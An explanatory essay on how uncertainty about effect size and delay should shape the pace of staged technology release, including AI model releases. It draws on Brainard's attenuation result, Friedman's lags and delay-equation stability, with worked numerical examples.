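# How uncertainty about effect size and delay should shape the pace of staged technology release

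## What is being decided when a technology is released in stages?

Staged release means opening a new technology to people in steps, each reaching more people or granting more power than the one before. Drug companies try a compound on small groups of volunteers before doctors may prescribe it. Software companies often send an update to a small share of users first, and some AI developers have let selected testers use a model before the public could. The company or regulator that sets the schedule, which economists call the planner, usually must set it without knowing how strong the technology's effects will be or when they will appear.

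AI companies' own rules mostly address whether to release a model at all. Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Oracle's Gambit* that these frameworks set thresholds beyond which a company must add safeguards or withhold a model. They contain no method for deciding when to release a model that meets these requirements.

### The parts of pace

A *stage* is a period during which access to a technology stays at one level. Planning a staged release involves three choices: how much access or capability each new stage adds (the *step size*), how long each stage lasts (the *holding time*), and the final level of access, which may include everyone who wants the technology or only a smaller group.

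The speed of a staged release depends on both the size of each step and the holding time between steps. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) analyses a cap on how far a technology may scale up per unit of time, which is the right thing to regulate for many purposes. But different schedules can have the same average speed. For example, multiplying the number of users by ten every month gives the same average as multiplying it by a hundred every two months. The two-month schedule gives the planner more time to observe before each decision, but each jump is much larger.

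Stages can differ in what is released, not only in how many people can use it. A developer interviewed for *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) proposed opening AI in stages, starting with research papers and the general architecture, then a hosted version that people can query, and only later the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system). Stages can also differ in who gets access. Landolt and colleagues study a *defender-first window* in cybersecurity, a period in which only selected defenders have access before general release. The same model helps defenders patch software and attackers break into it.

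### A service that grows tenfold each month

Suppose an online service opens with 1,000 users and can grow tenfold every month. At full speed it has 10,000 users after one month, a million after three and 100 million after five. Real products have grown faster. Gans (2024) notes in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* that ChatGPT reached 100 million users two months after its launch. Each user of the hypothetical service is known to gain 1 unit of benefit a month, but the harm is uncertain. There is a one-in-five chance that the service does society 2 units of harm per user each month, and a four-in-five chance that it does none.

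The *effect size* is how much good or harm one unit of release causes. Here the unit is one person's use for one month (a user-month). The benefit has an effect size of 1. The harm has an effect size of either 0 or 2, with a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.8. The *relative uncertainty*, v, is the standard deviation divided by the mean, which here is 2. A v of 0.1 would mean that the planner knows the harm to within about a tenth of its expected size, whereas a v of 2 means the planner hardly knows it. The service is worth having on average, with an expected net benefit of 0.6 per user-month (1 minus 0.4). If the harm is real, though, each user-month causes a net loss of 1.

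The *delay* is the time between a release and when somebody can observe its effect. Suppose it could be anywhere from one to four months. If it is one month, evidence about the first 1,000 users arrives just as the service is due to grow to 10,000. If it is four months, a million people are already using the service when that evidence arrives. Each extra month of delay means that ten times as many people have been exposed by the time the first evidence arrives.

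So a long delay can matter more than a severe effect. Suppose that the planner shuts the service down as soon as a harm shows, and that the shutdown ends the harm. The 2-unit harm with a four-month delay will have accumulated over 1,111,000 user-months, for a total of about 2.2 million units. A harm a hundred times as severe that shows after one month will total 200,000 units.

Both kinds of uncertainty differ from ordinary background noise. The result in a given month is (1 − h) × x + e, where x is the number of users, h is the harm per user-month and e is everything else that affects the result, such as changes in complaints, fraud or illness that would have happened without the service. Economists call e an additive shock, and its spread is the same whatever the planner does. The uncertainty that h adds to the result grows in proportion to x. The good and bad cases differ by 2,000 units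 a month with 1,000 users and by 2 million with a million users. The size of each step therefore also determines how much uncertainty the planner takes on.

The Bank of England's *Monetary policy and uncertainty* (1999) explains that, in the standard model of economic policy, a policy-maker who faces only additive shocks does best to act as if there were no uncertainty. That advice no longer holds when the strength of the policy's effect is uncertain. The article treats measurement error separately. Data on current conditions arrive late, and statisticians revise them, so the policy-maker may also be wrong about those conditions.

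### Doing less, going in steps, starting later

Advice to "be careful" can mean at least three things. *Attenuation* is acting less strongly than one would if the effect size were known, for instance by settling at a lower level of access. *Gradualism* is reaching a given level of access in several steps instead of one. *Postponement* is starting the original plan later.

A small example shows how much these differ. Suppose a planner who was sure of the effects would give 100,000 people access at once. Any harm appears two months after use begins, and the planner then withdraws the service immediately. The cautious plans below depart from the full release in different ways.

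| Plan | Users in months 1 to 6, in thousands | User-months over six months if there is no harm | User-months before a harm shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full release at once | 100, 100, 100, 100, 100, 100 | 600,000 | 200,000 |
| Attenuation | 80, 80, 80, 80, 80, 80 | 480,000 | 160,000 |
| Gradualism | 25, 50, 75, 100, 100, 100 | 450,000 | 75,000 |
| Postponement | 0, 0, 0, 100, 100, 100 | 300,000 | 200,000 |

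Over six months, attenuation and gradualism give up similar amounts of benefit, but gradualism cuts exposure before discovery by much more, provided that 25,000 users are enough to reveal the harm. Gradualism also stops giving up benefit in month 4, whereas the attenuated plan loses 20,000 user-months every month while it is in force. If the harm is never discovered, attenuation has the advantage that fewer people suffer it.

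Postponement is the worst option here because it gives up half the benefit, and just as many user-months pass before anyone sees the harm. It can be worthwhile only if somebody finds the harm, or a remedy for it, in the meantime. The 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development, which Gans quotes, included such a condition. It asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, for at least six months and to spend the time writing shared safety protocols.

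Central bankers have argued about these matters for longer than anyone in technology, and they too switch between meanings. The Banque de France quotes Jerome Powell, from his time as chair of the US Federal Reserve: "when unsure of the potency of a medicine, start with a somewhat smaller dose." A doctor could follow that rule while planning either to give less medicine overall or to reach the full dose by the end of the week.

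*Gradualism*, a speech Bernanke (2004) gave as a Federal Reserve governor, is clearer about the end point. Between January 2001 and June 2003, the Fed cut its main interest rate by 5.5 percentage points in thirteen moves. Bernanke contrasts this gradual approach with a "cold turkey" approach, in which policy-makers make their best guess of where the rate should end up and go there in one move.

Martin (1999) draws the most careful distinction in *Caution and gradualism in monetary policy under uncertainty*, using "conservatism" for a smaller response at a given moment, "gradualism" for a response spread over time, and "caution" for a smaller response in total. Conservatism and gradualism can occur without caution. Suppose a shock pushes inflation 100 units above target and never fades by itself. A central bank that offsets four-fifths of what remains in each period will offset 80 units, then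 16, then 3.2, with the total approaching the full 100. If part of the shock fades by itself, the bank does less in total than if it had acted at once.

Suppose a developer releases a technology to 80,000 users when 100,000 had seemed right. The developer may plan to keep the release smaller permanently, or may be taking a first step toward a larger one. An observer cannot tell which from the initial number of users alone.

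### Reversibility and learning

The table is based on the assumption that withdrawing a technology ends the harm. Returning to an earlier stage after a problem appears is called a *rollback*, and it works well for some technologies. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), an analysis of AI models whose weights anyone can download, notes that a provider that hosts a model on its own computers can monitor use and withdraw access. But nobody can recall weights that people have already copied.

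A step is *irreversible* when its effects remain even if the developer withdraws the release. This can happen for non-technical reasons. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, suggest that schools may be unable to give up AI language models even after it becomes clear that the models harm students' learning. When a step is irreversible, restraint has *option value*, the benefit a planner gets from keeping a choice open until more information arrives.

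That information can come in two ways. In *learning by waiting*, people find out about harms as time passes, however widely the technology is used, for example through laboratory tests and slow scientific work. In *learning by use*, they find out because people use the technology. Koh and Sanguanmoo point out that use can spread a dangerous technology irreversibly, while waiting delays the gains from a good one. Finding some side effects takes both, since they appear only after enough people have used the technology for long enough.

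### Where the question comes from

The question began in the economics of booms and slumps. After the Second World War, governments hoped to steady the economy by spending more in bad times and less in good ones. Friedman (1948), in *A Monetary and Fiscal Framework for Economic Stability*, warned that long and variable lags could make these corrections another random disturbance. He formalized the argument in the early 1950s. *Why Did Milton Friedman Win the Nobel Prize?*, an article on that early work, ranks this analysis as his most important contribution to the subject.

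Confidence in fine control grew despite Friedman's objection about delay. Jefferson (2024), in *Economic Uncertainty and the Evolution of Monetary Policymaking*, recalls that in the 1960s better statistical models and control methods borrowed from engineering raised hopes of smoothing out the business cycle. In 1967 the economist William Brainard added an objection about effect size, arguing that a policy-maker who is unsure how strongly a policy works should use it more cautiously. His model covered a single decision, so strictly it recommended attenuation, meaning a smaller response. *Partial Adjustment As Optimal Response in a Dynamic Brainard Model* later extended the model to a series of decisions and derived gradual adjustment from it.

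Attenuation and gradualism are not always the right responses to uncertainty. Reinhart (2003), in *Making Monetary Policy in an Uncertain World*, cites a substantial volume of work against treating them as general rules. Jefferson, speaking as vice chair of the Federal Reserve, likewise concluded that high uncertainty sometimes calls for quick action and sometimes for caution.

Economists have since applied the question to new technologies. Acemoglu and Lensman model an economy in which sectors can switch to a promising technology that may prove harmful, and some sectors will be unable to switch back. In their model, it is best to adopt slowly at first and faster as time passes without a disaster. They assume that people learn about the technology's harms by waiting. Gans assumes that people learn by using the technology, and often reaches the opposite recommendation, especially where adoption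 is reversible. Koh and Sanguanmoo include both kinds of learning in one model.

The analogy with central banking has limits. A central bank responds to a disturbance that it usually did not choose, and the disturbance continues if the bank holds back. A developer that holds back leaves things as they are, apart from the benefits forgone and whatever its rivals release. A central bank can also reverse an interest rate change at its next meeting, though not the effects the old rate has already had, while a developer cannot take back model weights it has released.

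## Why does uncertainty about the size of an effect favour a smaller step?

When the size of an effect is uncertain, a larger step has a less predictable outcome. If one big miss does more harm than several small ones, it can be better to take a smaller step than seems right and accept falling short on average. In *Uncertainty and the effectiveness of policy*, Brainard (1967) worked out how much smaller the step should be.

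### Brainard's calculation

A policy-maker wants to bring some quantity to zero, such as the distance between inflation and its target. Without any action the quantity will be x. Each unit of action lowers it by k + e, where k is the expected effect and e is the unknown error in that expectation. Random events then add u. (The letters differ from those in the earlier example of an online service, where x was the number of users.) After an action of size r, the outcome is

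y = x − (k + e)r + u

Both e and u average zero, with standard deviations σ and s, and neither helps to predict the other. The policy-maker's loss is y², so a miss of 20 is four times as bad as a miss of 10.

Barlevy, in *Policymaking under uncertainty*, sets out the solution. The average of a squared quantity equals the square of its average plus its variance, so the expected loss is

E(y²) = (x − kr)² + σ²r² + s²

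The first term is the cost of missing on average, and a bigger action reduces it until r reaches x/k. The second term is the cost of unpredictability, which rises with the square of the action. The loss is smallest when a little more action would add as much to the second term as it takes off the first. In symbols, −2k(x − kr) + 2σ²r = 0, which gives

r = x/(k + σ²/k) = (x/k) × 1/(1 + v²)

With no uncertainty about the effect, the best step is x/k. Uncertainty multiplies that step by 1/(1 + v²), where v is the relative uncertainty, σ/k. The table applies the formula to a gap of 100 with an expected effect of 1 per unit and no random events.

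| Relative uncertainty (v) | Best step, as a share of the full-knowledge step | Expected loss, best step | Expected loss, full-knowledge step | Expected loss, no action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99% | 99 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 0.5 | 80% | 2,000 | 2,500 | 10,000 |
| 1 | 50% | 5,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 2 | 20% | 8,000 | 40,000 | 10,000 |

Modest uncertainty hardly matters. If a policy-maker knows the effect to within a tenth, the best step is 1% smaller than it would be under certainty, and ignoring the uncertainty gives almost as good a result. But once v passes 1, meaning the standard deviation of the effect is larger than its expected size, acting on the best guess is worse on average than doing nothing.

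The same danger arises with real estimates. Economists often estimate a policy's effect and then calculate the best policy as if the estimate were exact. Montiel Olea, Plagborg-Møller and Wolf (2026), in *Optimal Policy With Noisy Sufficient Statistics*, show that this practice often produces actions worse than doing nothing, and that its expected loss can be infinite. This is because the calculation divides by the estimate of k, so an estimate close to zero produces an enormous action.

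Random events, by contrast, do not affect the choice of step. Their variance, s², adds the same amount to the expected loss whatever the value of r. If s were 200, every expected loss in the table would rise by 40,000 and the best step would not change. *Seventy Years of Identifying the Phillips Curve and the Policy Rule* (2026) traces this result about additive shocks to the 1950s.

### How large is v in practice?

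Central banks have decades of data on the effects of interest rates. Williams (2013), in *A Defense of Moderation in Monetary Policy*, used American data from 1960 to 2012 to estimate v at about 0.45 for the effect of interest rates on output, which implies a response 83% as large as under full knowledge. The Federal Reserve had only a few years of experience with large bond purchases. Other economists' estimates put v for those purchases at about 1, which halves the response.

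Williams then simulated the decade from 2013. Policy that ignored the uncertainty had an expected loss of 25.4, compared with 14.8 for policy that allowed for it. The cautious policy was still a large stimulus, and it worked like insurance. Ignoring the uncertainty would have been better only if the true uncertainty was less than about 60% of the estimate.

The cautious policy also left output and inflation below target for years in the central forecast, and would have looked like a mistake to anyone who considered only that forecast. Similarly, a planner who follows Brainard's rule in a staged release expects to leave some benefit unclaimed, so unclaimed benefit alone does not prove that the release is too small.

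A new technology is like an untried policy tool. *Macroprudential policy under uncertainty* applies Brainard's model to regulators who were about to use two tools for protecting the financial system, with no record of either tool's impact. In such cases v is a matter of judgement, and the judgement matters because raising v from 1 to 2 cuts the best step from 50% to 20%.

### From hitting a target to limiting harm

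The planner of a release is usually weighing benefit against harm, with no target to hit. Brainard's formula carries over if the cost of the harm grows with the square of the total effect. Let r be the number of users, B the benefit from each, and h the effect of each on whatever suffers the harm. The total effect is hr, and its cost to society is (c/2)(hr)², where c sets how steeply the cost rises. If h has mean μ and standard deviation σ, the average of h² is μ² + σ², so

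expected net benefit = Br − (c/2)(μ² + σ²)r²

This is highest when

r = B/(c(μ² + σ²)) = B/(cμ²) × 1/(1 + v²)

The shrinkage factor is the same as before. Uncertainty about B makes no difference if B and h are independent, because benefit is proportional to use.

The two problems differ in which effect is uncertain. In Brainard's version, it is the effect that makes the action worth taking. When that effect is weaker, closing the same gap takes more action, but v is also higher, which favours less. *The Effect of Uncertainty on Monetary Policy* (2000) notes that the rise in v outweighs the need for more action once the expected effect is less than one standard deviation from zero, so a still weaker tool should be used less. In a release, the uncertain effect is the harm, and a lower expected harm always favours a larger step.

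In the online service example, h has a one-in-five chance of being 2, and v is 2. We now assume that the cost of harm grows with the square of the total effect, and choose c so that the best number of users would be 100,000 if h were known to equal its mean of 0.4. With h uncertain, the best number is 20,000.

| Users | Monthly result if h is 0 | Monthly result if h is 2 | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
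| 100,000 | +100,000 | −1,150,000 | −150,000 |
| 20,000 | +20,000 | −30,000 | +10,000 |

The smaller release has a price. Four times out of five the service is harmless, and 80,000 people have gone without it for nothing.

Brainard also pointed out that a policy's effectiveness depends on both the size and the predictability of the response. For the service, predictability matters more. A safeguard that halved the expected harm per user but left the standard deviation at 0.8 would raise the best number of users from 20,000 to about 23,500, while one that halved the standard deviation but left the mean unchanged would raise it to 50,000. The formula squares both μ and σ, so the larger one dominates. A planner who knows very little about a harm may therefore gain more from ruling out the worst cases than from making the typical case milder.

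### Harm has to grow faster than use

These results depend on the squared term in the harm. In the service's original version, harm was proportional to use, and the expected net benefit of 0.6 per user did not depend on the standard deviation. With proportional harm, a planner who cares about the expected result should admit everyone if the average user brings more benefit than harm, and nobody otherwise, whether v is 0.1 or 2.

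*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a model of companies deciding whether to adopt AI, contains the same contrast. The value of deploying at once depends only on the mean of the uncertain payoff, while the value of being able to commit later rises with its spread. This is because a company that can still decide not to commit keeps the gains from good outcomes and avoids most of the losses from bad ones.

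The planner has to ask whether doubling the effect would more than double the harm. Often it would. A town's fraud investigators may cope with fifty cases a month but fall behind at five hundred. Workers who lose their jobs a few at a time find new ones more easily than thousands who all look at once. But a skin cream that gives one user in a hundred a rash does only ten times as much harm with ten times as many users. Some harms level off. After a secret has leaked, for example, further leaks add little. In that case, a wider spread of possible effects lowers the expected harm, so uncertainty favours a larger step.

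Martin defends the squared loss as less restrictive than it looks because it approximates many other loss functions. This defence is reasonable for smooth loss functions, but not for harms that appear only beyond some hidden threshold. If harm is partly proportional and partly squared, the shrinkage factor is unchanged. But if the squared part is small, the best number of users may, even after shrinkage, exceed the number of people who want the technology, in which case the uncertainty has no effect on the decision.

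A developer's payoff may differ from society's. In Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, the firm's payoff is a convex function of society's, either because other people bear part of the harm or because the firm captures an outsized share of the gains. Suppose the developer of the service keeps the whole net benefit when things go well, but can lose at most 50,000 units before going bankrupt. With 100,000 users, it expects to gain 70,000 units a month, while society expects to lose 150,000. Uncertainty therefore gives this developer no reason to choose the small release that is best for society.

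### When one small step becomes several

When the policy-maker can act again, later steps can address whatever gap the first one leaves. If the gap starts at 100, v is 1, and the effect size is drawn independently at each step, the best choice is always to aim to close half of the remaining gap. The expected gap then falls from 100 to 50, then 25, then 12.5. Economists call this *partial adjustment*.

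The number of steps depends heavily on v, because each step leaves an expected v²/(1 + v²) of the gap. Bringing the expected gap below a tenth of its original size takes two steps if v is 0.5, four if v is 1 and eleven if v is 2. These are averages, and the policy-maker recalculates from the actual remaining gap. A first step of 50 closes the whole gap if the effect turns out to be 2, and none of it if the effect turns out to be 0.

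According to Martin, the pattern requires that the gap persist from one period to the next, that moving carry a risk, and that large moves be disproportionately harmful.

It is less obvious that a technology release meets these conditions. That largely depends on whether the uncertain harm comes from the increase in use or from the level of use. If each new intake of users causes a temporary disruption, such as a rush of support requests, several small intakes can reach the same level of use as one large intake with less risk. But if the harm depends on how many people are using the service, and h stays as uncertain as before, the planner's second calculation is identical to the first and again gives 20,000 users. Brainard's result then doesn't justify a further step until somebody has learned something or made the technology safer.

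Whether policy-makers can learn from past results depends on the source of the uncertainty. In Martin's model, the effect size changes randomly every period, so past results give no guidance. *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026) interprets Brainard's uncertainty as sampling variability: the effect is fixed, but the policy-maker has only a rough estimate of it, which past results can improve. The two interpretations give the same answer for a single decision but different answers for a series of decisions.

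If the effect is fixed and the first step reveals it, one small step may be enough before the final one. A policy-maker who takes a step of 50 and sees the gap shrink by 75 knows that the effect is 1.5 per unit, and can close the remaining 25 with a step of about 17. For the online service, a first stage that showed that h is 0 would justify opening to everybody at once. If it showed that h is 2, the best number of users would be 4,000. Neither result would justify a third or fourth stage. A long series of small steps makes sense when learning is slow, or when each stage adds a new uncertainty, for example by reaching a different kind of user.

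Background noise was irrelevant to the single decision, but it limits what the policy-maker can learn from a step. The policy-maker infers the effect by dividing the observed change by the size of the step, r, so noise with a standard deviation of s causes an error of about s/r. If s is 10, a step of 50 measures the effect to within about 0.2 per unit. A step of 10 measures it to within about 1, which is no better than the original guess when v is 1. *The Effect of Uncertainty on Monetary Policy* reports a similar argument by the economist Volker Wieland, that cautious policy-makers miss out on experiments from which they would learn how the economy works. The same paper warns that experiments can be particularly harmful when effects are not linear, which is also when caution is most useful.

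### How far Brainard meant the result to go

Barlevy complains that people sometimes cite the result as a general rule for coping with uncertainty, although Brainard limited it to certain kinds. The calculation above assumes that the policy's effect is independent of the disturbance it is meant to offset. Brainard showed that if the two are correlated, the best step can be larger than under full knowledge. The best step also depends on which quantity is uncertain. Shupp (1976), in *Uncertainty and Optimal Policy Intensity in Fiscal and Incomes Policies*, found that uncertainty about how strongly a slump carries over into the next period called for a more vigorous response.

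Alan Blinder, a former vice chair of the Federal Reserve, summed up Brainard's advice: work out the right response as if there were no uncertainty "and then do less". According to *The Implications of Uncertainty for Monetary Policy* (1999), Blinder thought this advice extremely wise but admitted that it was not robust.

The advice to take a smaller step can be pushed too far. Brainard's rule never recommends complete inaction as long as the expected effect is above zero. Montiel Olea and colleagues prove that with more than one target, the only rule with the best worst-case guarantee is to ignore the data and never act, though they do not recommend it. With a single policy instrument, a damped rule like Brainard's is at most about 10% worse than doing nothing in the worst case, and far better when the evidence is good. This matters to anyone who wants proof of safety before a first release,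 because total refusal adds surprisingly little protection in this model.

They also advise policy-makers to prefer an unbiased but noisy estimate to a precise one that may be biased, because damping allows for noise in an estimate but cannot remove bias. By that reasoning, a trial with a few hundred people chosen at random could guide a release better than one with 50,000 enthusiasts.

### Several channels instead of one

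Brainard found that when the effects of policy instruments are uncertain, the best policy generally uses every available instrument, even for a single target. If the strength of one instrument were known, that instrument would be enough. Combining instruments reduces risk in the same way as diversifying investments. If the errors in different instruments are independent, some will partly cancel others, so the policy-maker can safely do more in total.

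A planner can apply this to release by dividing users equally among n channels, each with its own uncertain harm per user. If the harms are independent, v² in the shrinkage factor becomes v²/n. For the online service, where v is 2, a single channel supports 20,000 users, while four independent channels would support 50,000 in total, or 12,500 each.

Williams reached nearly the opposite conclusion about interest rates and bond purchases, that policymakers should rely on the less uncertain tool and use the other only when the first has reached its limit. In that model, both tools act on the economy through the same uncertain link, and bond purchases add an uncertainty of their own, so combining the tools provides no diversification.

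Many releases look more like Williams's case than Brainard's. A developer might offer one AI model through its own app, through other companies' products and through a direct connection for programmers. Those channels have different users and safeguards, so some of their harms will be independent, but a dangerous ability in the model itself would be present in all of them. If the harms in four channels had a correlation of 0.5, the service could support about 28,600 users in total. With a correlation of 1, it could support only 20,000. Releasing four differently designed products would therefore offer more protection than releasing one product through four channels.

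## Does delay call for smaller steps or for longer waits between them?

Brainard's policy-maker sees the result of each step before choosing the next, but in many releases the result arrives too late for that. If the online service grows tenfold a month and its harm takes three months to show, evidence about the first 1,000 users arrives when the service already has a million.

Let g be the factor by which each step multiplies the number of users, H the holding time and τ (tau) the delay. By the time evidence about one stage arrives, the number of users has grown by a factor of about

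g^(τ/H)

which in the example is 10^(3/1), or 1,000. The planner can reduce this factor with smaller steps (a lower g) or longer waits (a higher H). Longer waits have an extra advantage. Once H exceeds τ, the evidence arrives before the next step, so there is no growth in the meantime, however large that next step will be.

The table compares four schedules, assuming that the first 1,000 users are enough to reveal the harm and that the planner closes the service as soon as the harm appears.

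| Schedule | User-months before the harm shows | Time from 1,000 to 100 million users if there is no harm |
|---|---|---|
| Tenfold every month | 111,000 | 5 months |
| Double every month | 7,000 | 17 months |
| Tenfold every three months | 3,000 | 15 months |
| Double every three months | 3,000 | 51 months |

Growing tenfold every three months is safer and faster than doubling every month. Doubling every three months takes more than three times as long as growing tenfold every three months and, for this harm, is no safer. Small steps could still help against harms that begin only above some number of users, especially if those harms take time to appear.

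If a planner has a deadline and waits for the evidence from each step before taking the next, a longer delay requires larger steps. Suppose the service must reach 100 million users within a year. A three-month delay leaves time for four steps, each multiplying the number of users by about 18. A six-month delay leaves time for only two, each multiplying it by about 316. If such jumps are unacceptable, the planner has to extend the deadline or take some steps before the evidence is in.

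The relevant delay also continues after harm becomes visible. Friedman divided the lag in economic policy into three parts: the time it takes to recognise the need for action, to act, and for the action to have an effect. Automatic responses remove the first and can make the second very short, but can do little about the third. A developer could decide in advance to stop admitting users when complaints pass a set level. That would save the weeks a committee might spend deciding, but it would not make a slow harm appear any sooner.

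### Why late corrections can make things worse

*The Importance of Stable Money* (Bordo and Schwartz, 1983) summarises the formal version of Friedman's warning about lags, in which a policy has to match the disturbance in both timing and size or it may add to the instability.

The argument is easiest to see with variances. Let the disturbance have standard deviation σ₁, the policy's effect σ₂, and the correlation between them ρ. The variance of the total is

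σ₁² + σ₂² + 2ρσ₁σ₂

A perfectly timed policy has a correlation (ρ) of −1 with the disturbance and can cancel it completely. A policy as large as the disturbance reduces the variance only if ρ is below −0.5, and if ρ is zero, any policy makes the economy less stable. The best size for the policy is −ρσ₁, where σ₁ is the standard deviation of the disturbance, so the response should be smaller when the timing is worse, even when the policy-maker knows exactly how strong the effect will be.

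In a hypothetical economy with a regular 48-month cycle, a policy counteracts each swing with an effect of equal size. If the effect arrives eight months late, its correlation with the original swings, ρ, is −0.5, and the economy fluctuates as much as it would without the policy. Halving the policy's strength would then reduce the variance by a quarter. If the effect arrives twelve months late, ρ is zero and the full-strength policy doubles the variance.

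Friedman (1968), in *The Role of Monetary Policy*, described the Federal Reserve's usual practice as "too late and too much". He thought the Fed was right to slow money growth in early 1966, but that it acted at least a year late and too sharply. At the end of that year it reversed course and went too far the other way. Friedman blamed the Fed's habit of responding to current conditions with actions that would affect the economy only six to fifteen months later. He proposed that the Fed stop reacting and let the money supply grow at a steady rate, perhaps 3 to 5% a year.

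Estimates of the lag between changes in money growth and turns in business activity vary widely. According to Bordo and Schwartz, money growth peaked an average of 16 months before business did over the 18 peacetime business cycles since 1870. Cagan and Schwartz (1987), in *How Feasible Is a Flexible Monetary Policy?*, measured from sharp changes in money growth and found a median lag of only two quarters. In individual cases, business turned anywhere from two quarters before the change in money to eight quarters after it. Average lags from statistical models ranged from 1.2 to 6.1 quarters. Gordon (1978), in *What Can Stabilization Policy Achieve?*, thought that economists had overstated both the length and the variability of the lag. In four episodes after the Korean War, recession began six to ten months after the tightest month of monetary policy.

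The record of active policy is mixed too. Bordo and Schwartz report that a steady rule would have outperformed the Fed between the world wars, while most studies of the period from the end of the Second World War to the mid-1960s found that the Fed's discretion did better. A study of nine industrial countries from the late 1960s to the late 1970s again found that the rule did better. Friedman showed that late corrections can do harm, but whether they do depends on how late they are and how strongly policy-makers act.

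### A long lag and a variable lag have opposite effects

Cooper and Fischer (1972), in *Stabilization Policy and Lags*, separated the length of the lag from its variability, which Friedman had treated together. In their model, output misses its target by y, and part of each miss carries over into the next period:

yₜ = βyₜ₋₁ + wₜ + uₜ

Here β is the share that carries over, u is a new random disturbance with a variance of 1, and w is the combined effect of present and past policy. In the simplest version, a policy action p has some effect at once and a gradually fading effect afterwards:

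wₜ = λwₜ₋₁ + (1 − λ)(1 − β)pₜ

The average policy lag from λ is λ/(1 − λ) periods, so it rises from one period at λ = 0.5 to four at λ = 0.8. The policy-maker responds to the latest miss and to the latest change in the miss. Cooper and Fischer compared the long-run variance of output under each policy with the variance under a steady policy that ignores the misses.

When the lags were long but constant, the best policy used larger actions. Suppose that output is 10 above its target, half of that gap persists into the next period (β = 0.5), and four-fifths of a policy action's effect carries over from each period to the next (λ = 0.8). Without a response, the gap will be 5 in the next period. Only a tenth of a policy action works at once, so the policy-maker needs an action of −50 to cancel that 5. Four-fifths of the effect then carries over, and the policy-maker cancels it with an action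 of +40 in the following period. No further action is needed. With a shorter lag (λ = 0.5), actions of −20 and +10 would be enough.

This works only because the policy-maker knows how much of the earlier action has yet to take effect. If a quarter of the action takes effect at once, instead of a tenth, the action of −50 moves output by −12.5 and turns a miss of 5 into a miss of −7.5, which is worse than if the policy-maker had done nothing.

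Cooper and Fischer modelled variable lags by letting β change randomly from period to period, which makes both the economy's persistence and the effect of policy unpredictable. The table gives their results for an average β of 0.5, a λ of 0.8, and a policy whose effect builds up before it fades.

| Standard deviation of β | Strength of the best response to a change in the miss | Variance of output, best policy | Variance of output, steady policy |
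|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.4 | 1.11 | 1.33 |
| 0.06 | 9.0 | 1.17 | 1.34 |
| 0.12 | 4.5 | 1.26 | 1.36 |
| 0.17 | 2.75 | 1.32 | 1.39 |

As the lag became more variable, the best response to changes in output fell by four-fifths, and the benefit of active policy shrank from a 17% reduction in variance to 5%. The best response to how far output was from its target changed much less. This is because a change in output is the difference between two readings, and variable lags make both less reliable as a guide to the latest disturbance.

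Cooper and Fischer proved that a weak response in the right direction always beats a steady policy if misses tend to persist (β above zero), however long or variable the lags are. Strong responses are riskier, and the range of responses that beat a steady policy narrows as variability increases. This is why Gordon could read the same analysis as allowing a steady rule to outperform a more active policy.

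In a staged release, a steady policy corresponds to a fixed timetable that ignores reports of harm. If the result also holds for staged release, even a planner who has little trust in the timing of those reports should slow the timetable a little in response to them.

The proof rests on assumptions that favour active policy. Cooper and Fischer assumed that the policy-maker knows how the lags vary, and that the pattern never changes. They had also dropped an earlier version in which only the lag in policy varied, because that randomness put only active policy at a disadvantage. Cagan and Schwartz were more sceptical about vigorous action. They calculated the money growth needed to hit a target within a few quarters, and found a path so complex that a small error in following it could destabilise the economy.

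### Reacting to old data

Control theory, the branch of engineering and mathematics that studies systems such as thermostats and autopilots, has a simpler result that seems to contradict Cooper and Fischer. Let x be the gap between where something is and where it should be. A controller corrects the gap continuously, but sees it only after a delay of τ:

x′(t) = −Kx(t − τ)

The left side is the rate at which the gap changes, and K is the strength of the correction. If K is 0.1 a month, the controller removes a tenth of the observed gap each month. As Haskovec (2020), in *Exponential decay for negative feedback loop with distributed delay*, sets out, the behaviour depends only on K times τ:

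- If Kτ is at most 1/e, or about 0.37, the gap can close smoothly.
- If Kτ is between 1/e and π/2, or about 1.57, the gap swings back and forth around zero, but the swings die out.
- If Kτ is above π/2, the swings grow without limit.

Substituting trial solutions into the equation gives both limits. A smooth decline has the form x = e^(−st), which fits the equation only if Kτ = sτ × e^(−sτ). The right side is never larger than 1/e, so no smooth decline exists when Kτ is above 1/e. A steady swing has the form x = cos(ωt), which fits only if ω = K and Kτ = π/2. Each full swing then takes four times the delay, as *Delayed Dynamics with Transient Resonating Oscillations* (2022) also reports.

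Suppose that the online service has 150,000 users when only 100,000 would be safe. The planner's figures are three months old, and each month the planner removes 60% of the excess they show. After three months, 90,000 users have gone and the service is 40,000 below the safe number. But the figures still show too many users, so the planner keeps removing people until only 35,000 are left. The service is now further from the safe number than when the planner started, and the next swing will be larger still.

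A planner who corrects continuously on data that is three months old can remove about 12% of the gap each month without causing any swings. Above 52%, the swings grow. Doubling the delay halves both limits, so for this kind of planner, a longer delay calls for smaller steps.

A planner who waits to see the result of each step before taking the next can take larger steps. If the effect size is known, one step can close the whole gap. Continuous correction at the fastest pace that avoids swings eventually removes only about 63% of the remaining gap in each period of length τ. Waiting is therefore both safer and faster here. Its main drawback is that the planner cannot respond to a new disturbance until the next decision. If the effect size is also uncertain, Brainard's shrinkage still applies to each step.

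### Why the two results differ

In Cooper and Fischer's simplest version, part of every action's effect is immediate. A policy-maker who knows how the effect is spread over time can act strongly enough to get the necessary effect now, then offset the delayed part as it arrives. In the delay equation, an action has no visible effect until the full delay τ has passed, and the controller does not account for corrections it has already made.

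The two models also treat a longer lag differently. Cooper and Fischer keep the total long-run effect of an action constant, so a longer lag means a smaller effect in each period. This explains their finding that longer lags make a given response less likely to destabilise the economy. In the delay equation, a longer lag makes the effect of a correction appear later in the controller's data but does not weaken it.

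*Optimal linear stability condition for scalar differential equations with distributed delay* (Bernard and Crauste, 2014) proves that if a single fixed delay gives a stable result, delays spread around the same average do too. *Distributed delays stabilize negative feedback loops* (2009) notes that counter-examples exist for more general equations. If delays follow an exponential distribution, in which short delays are the most common and a few are very long, the swings never grow, however strong the correction. But swings begin once K times the average delay passes 0.25, which is lower than the 0.37 for a fixed delay.

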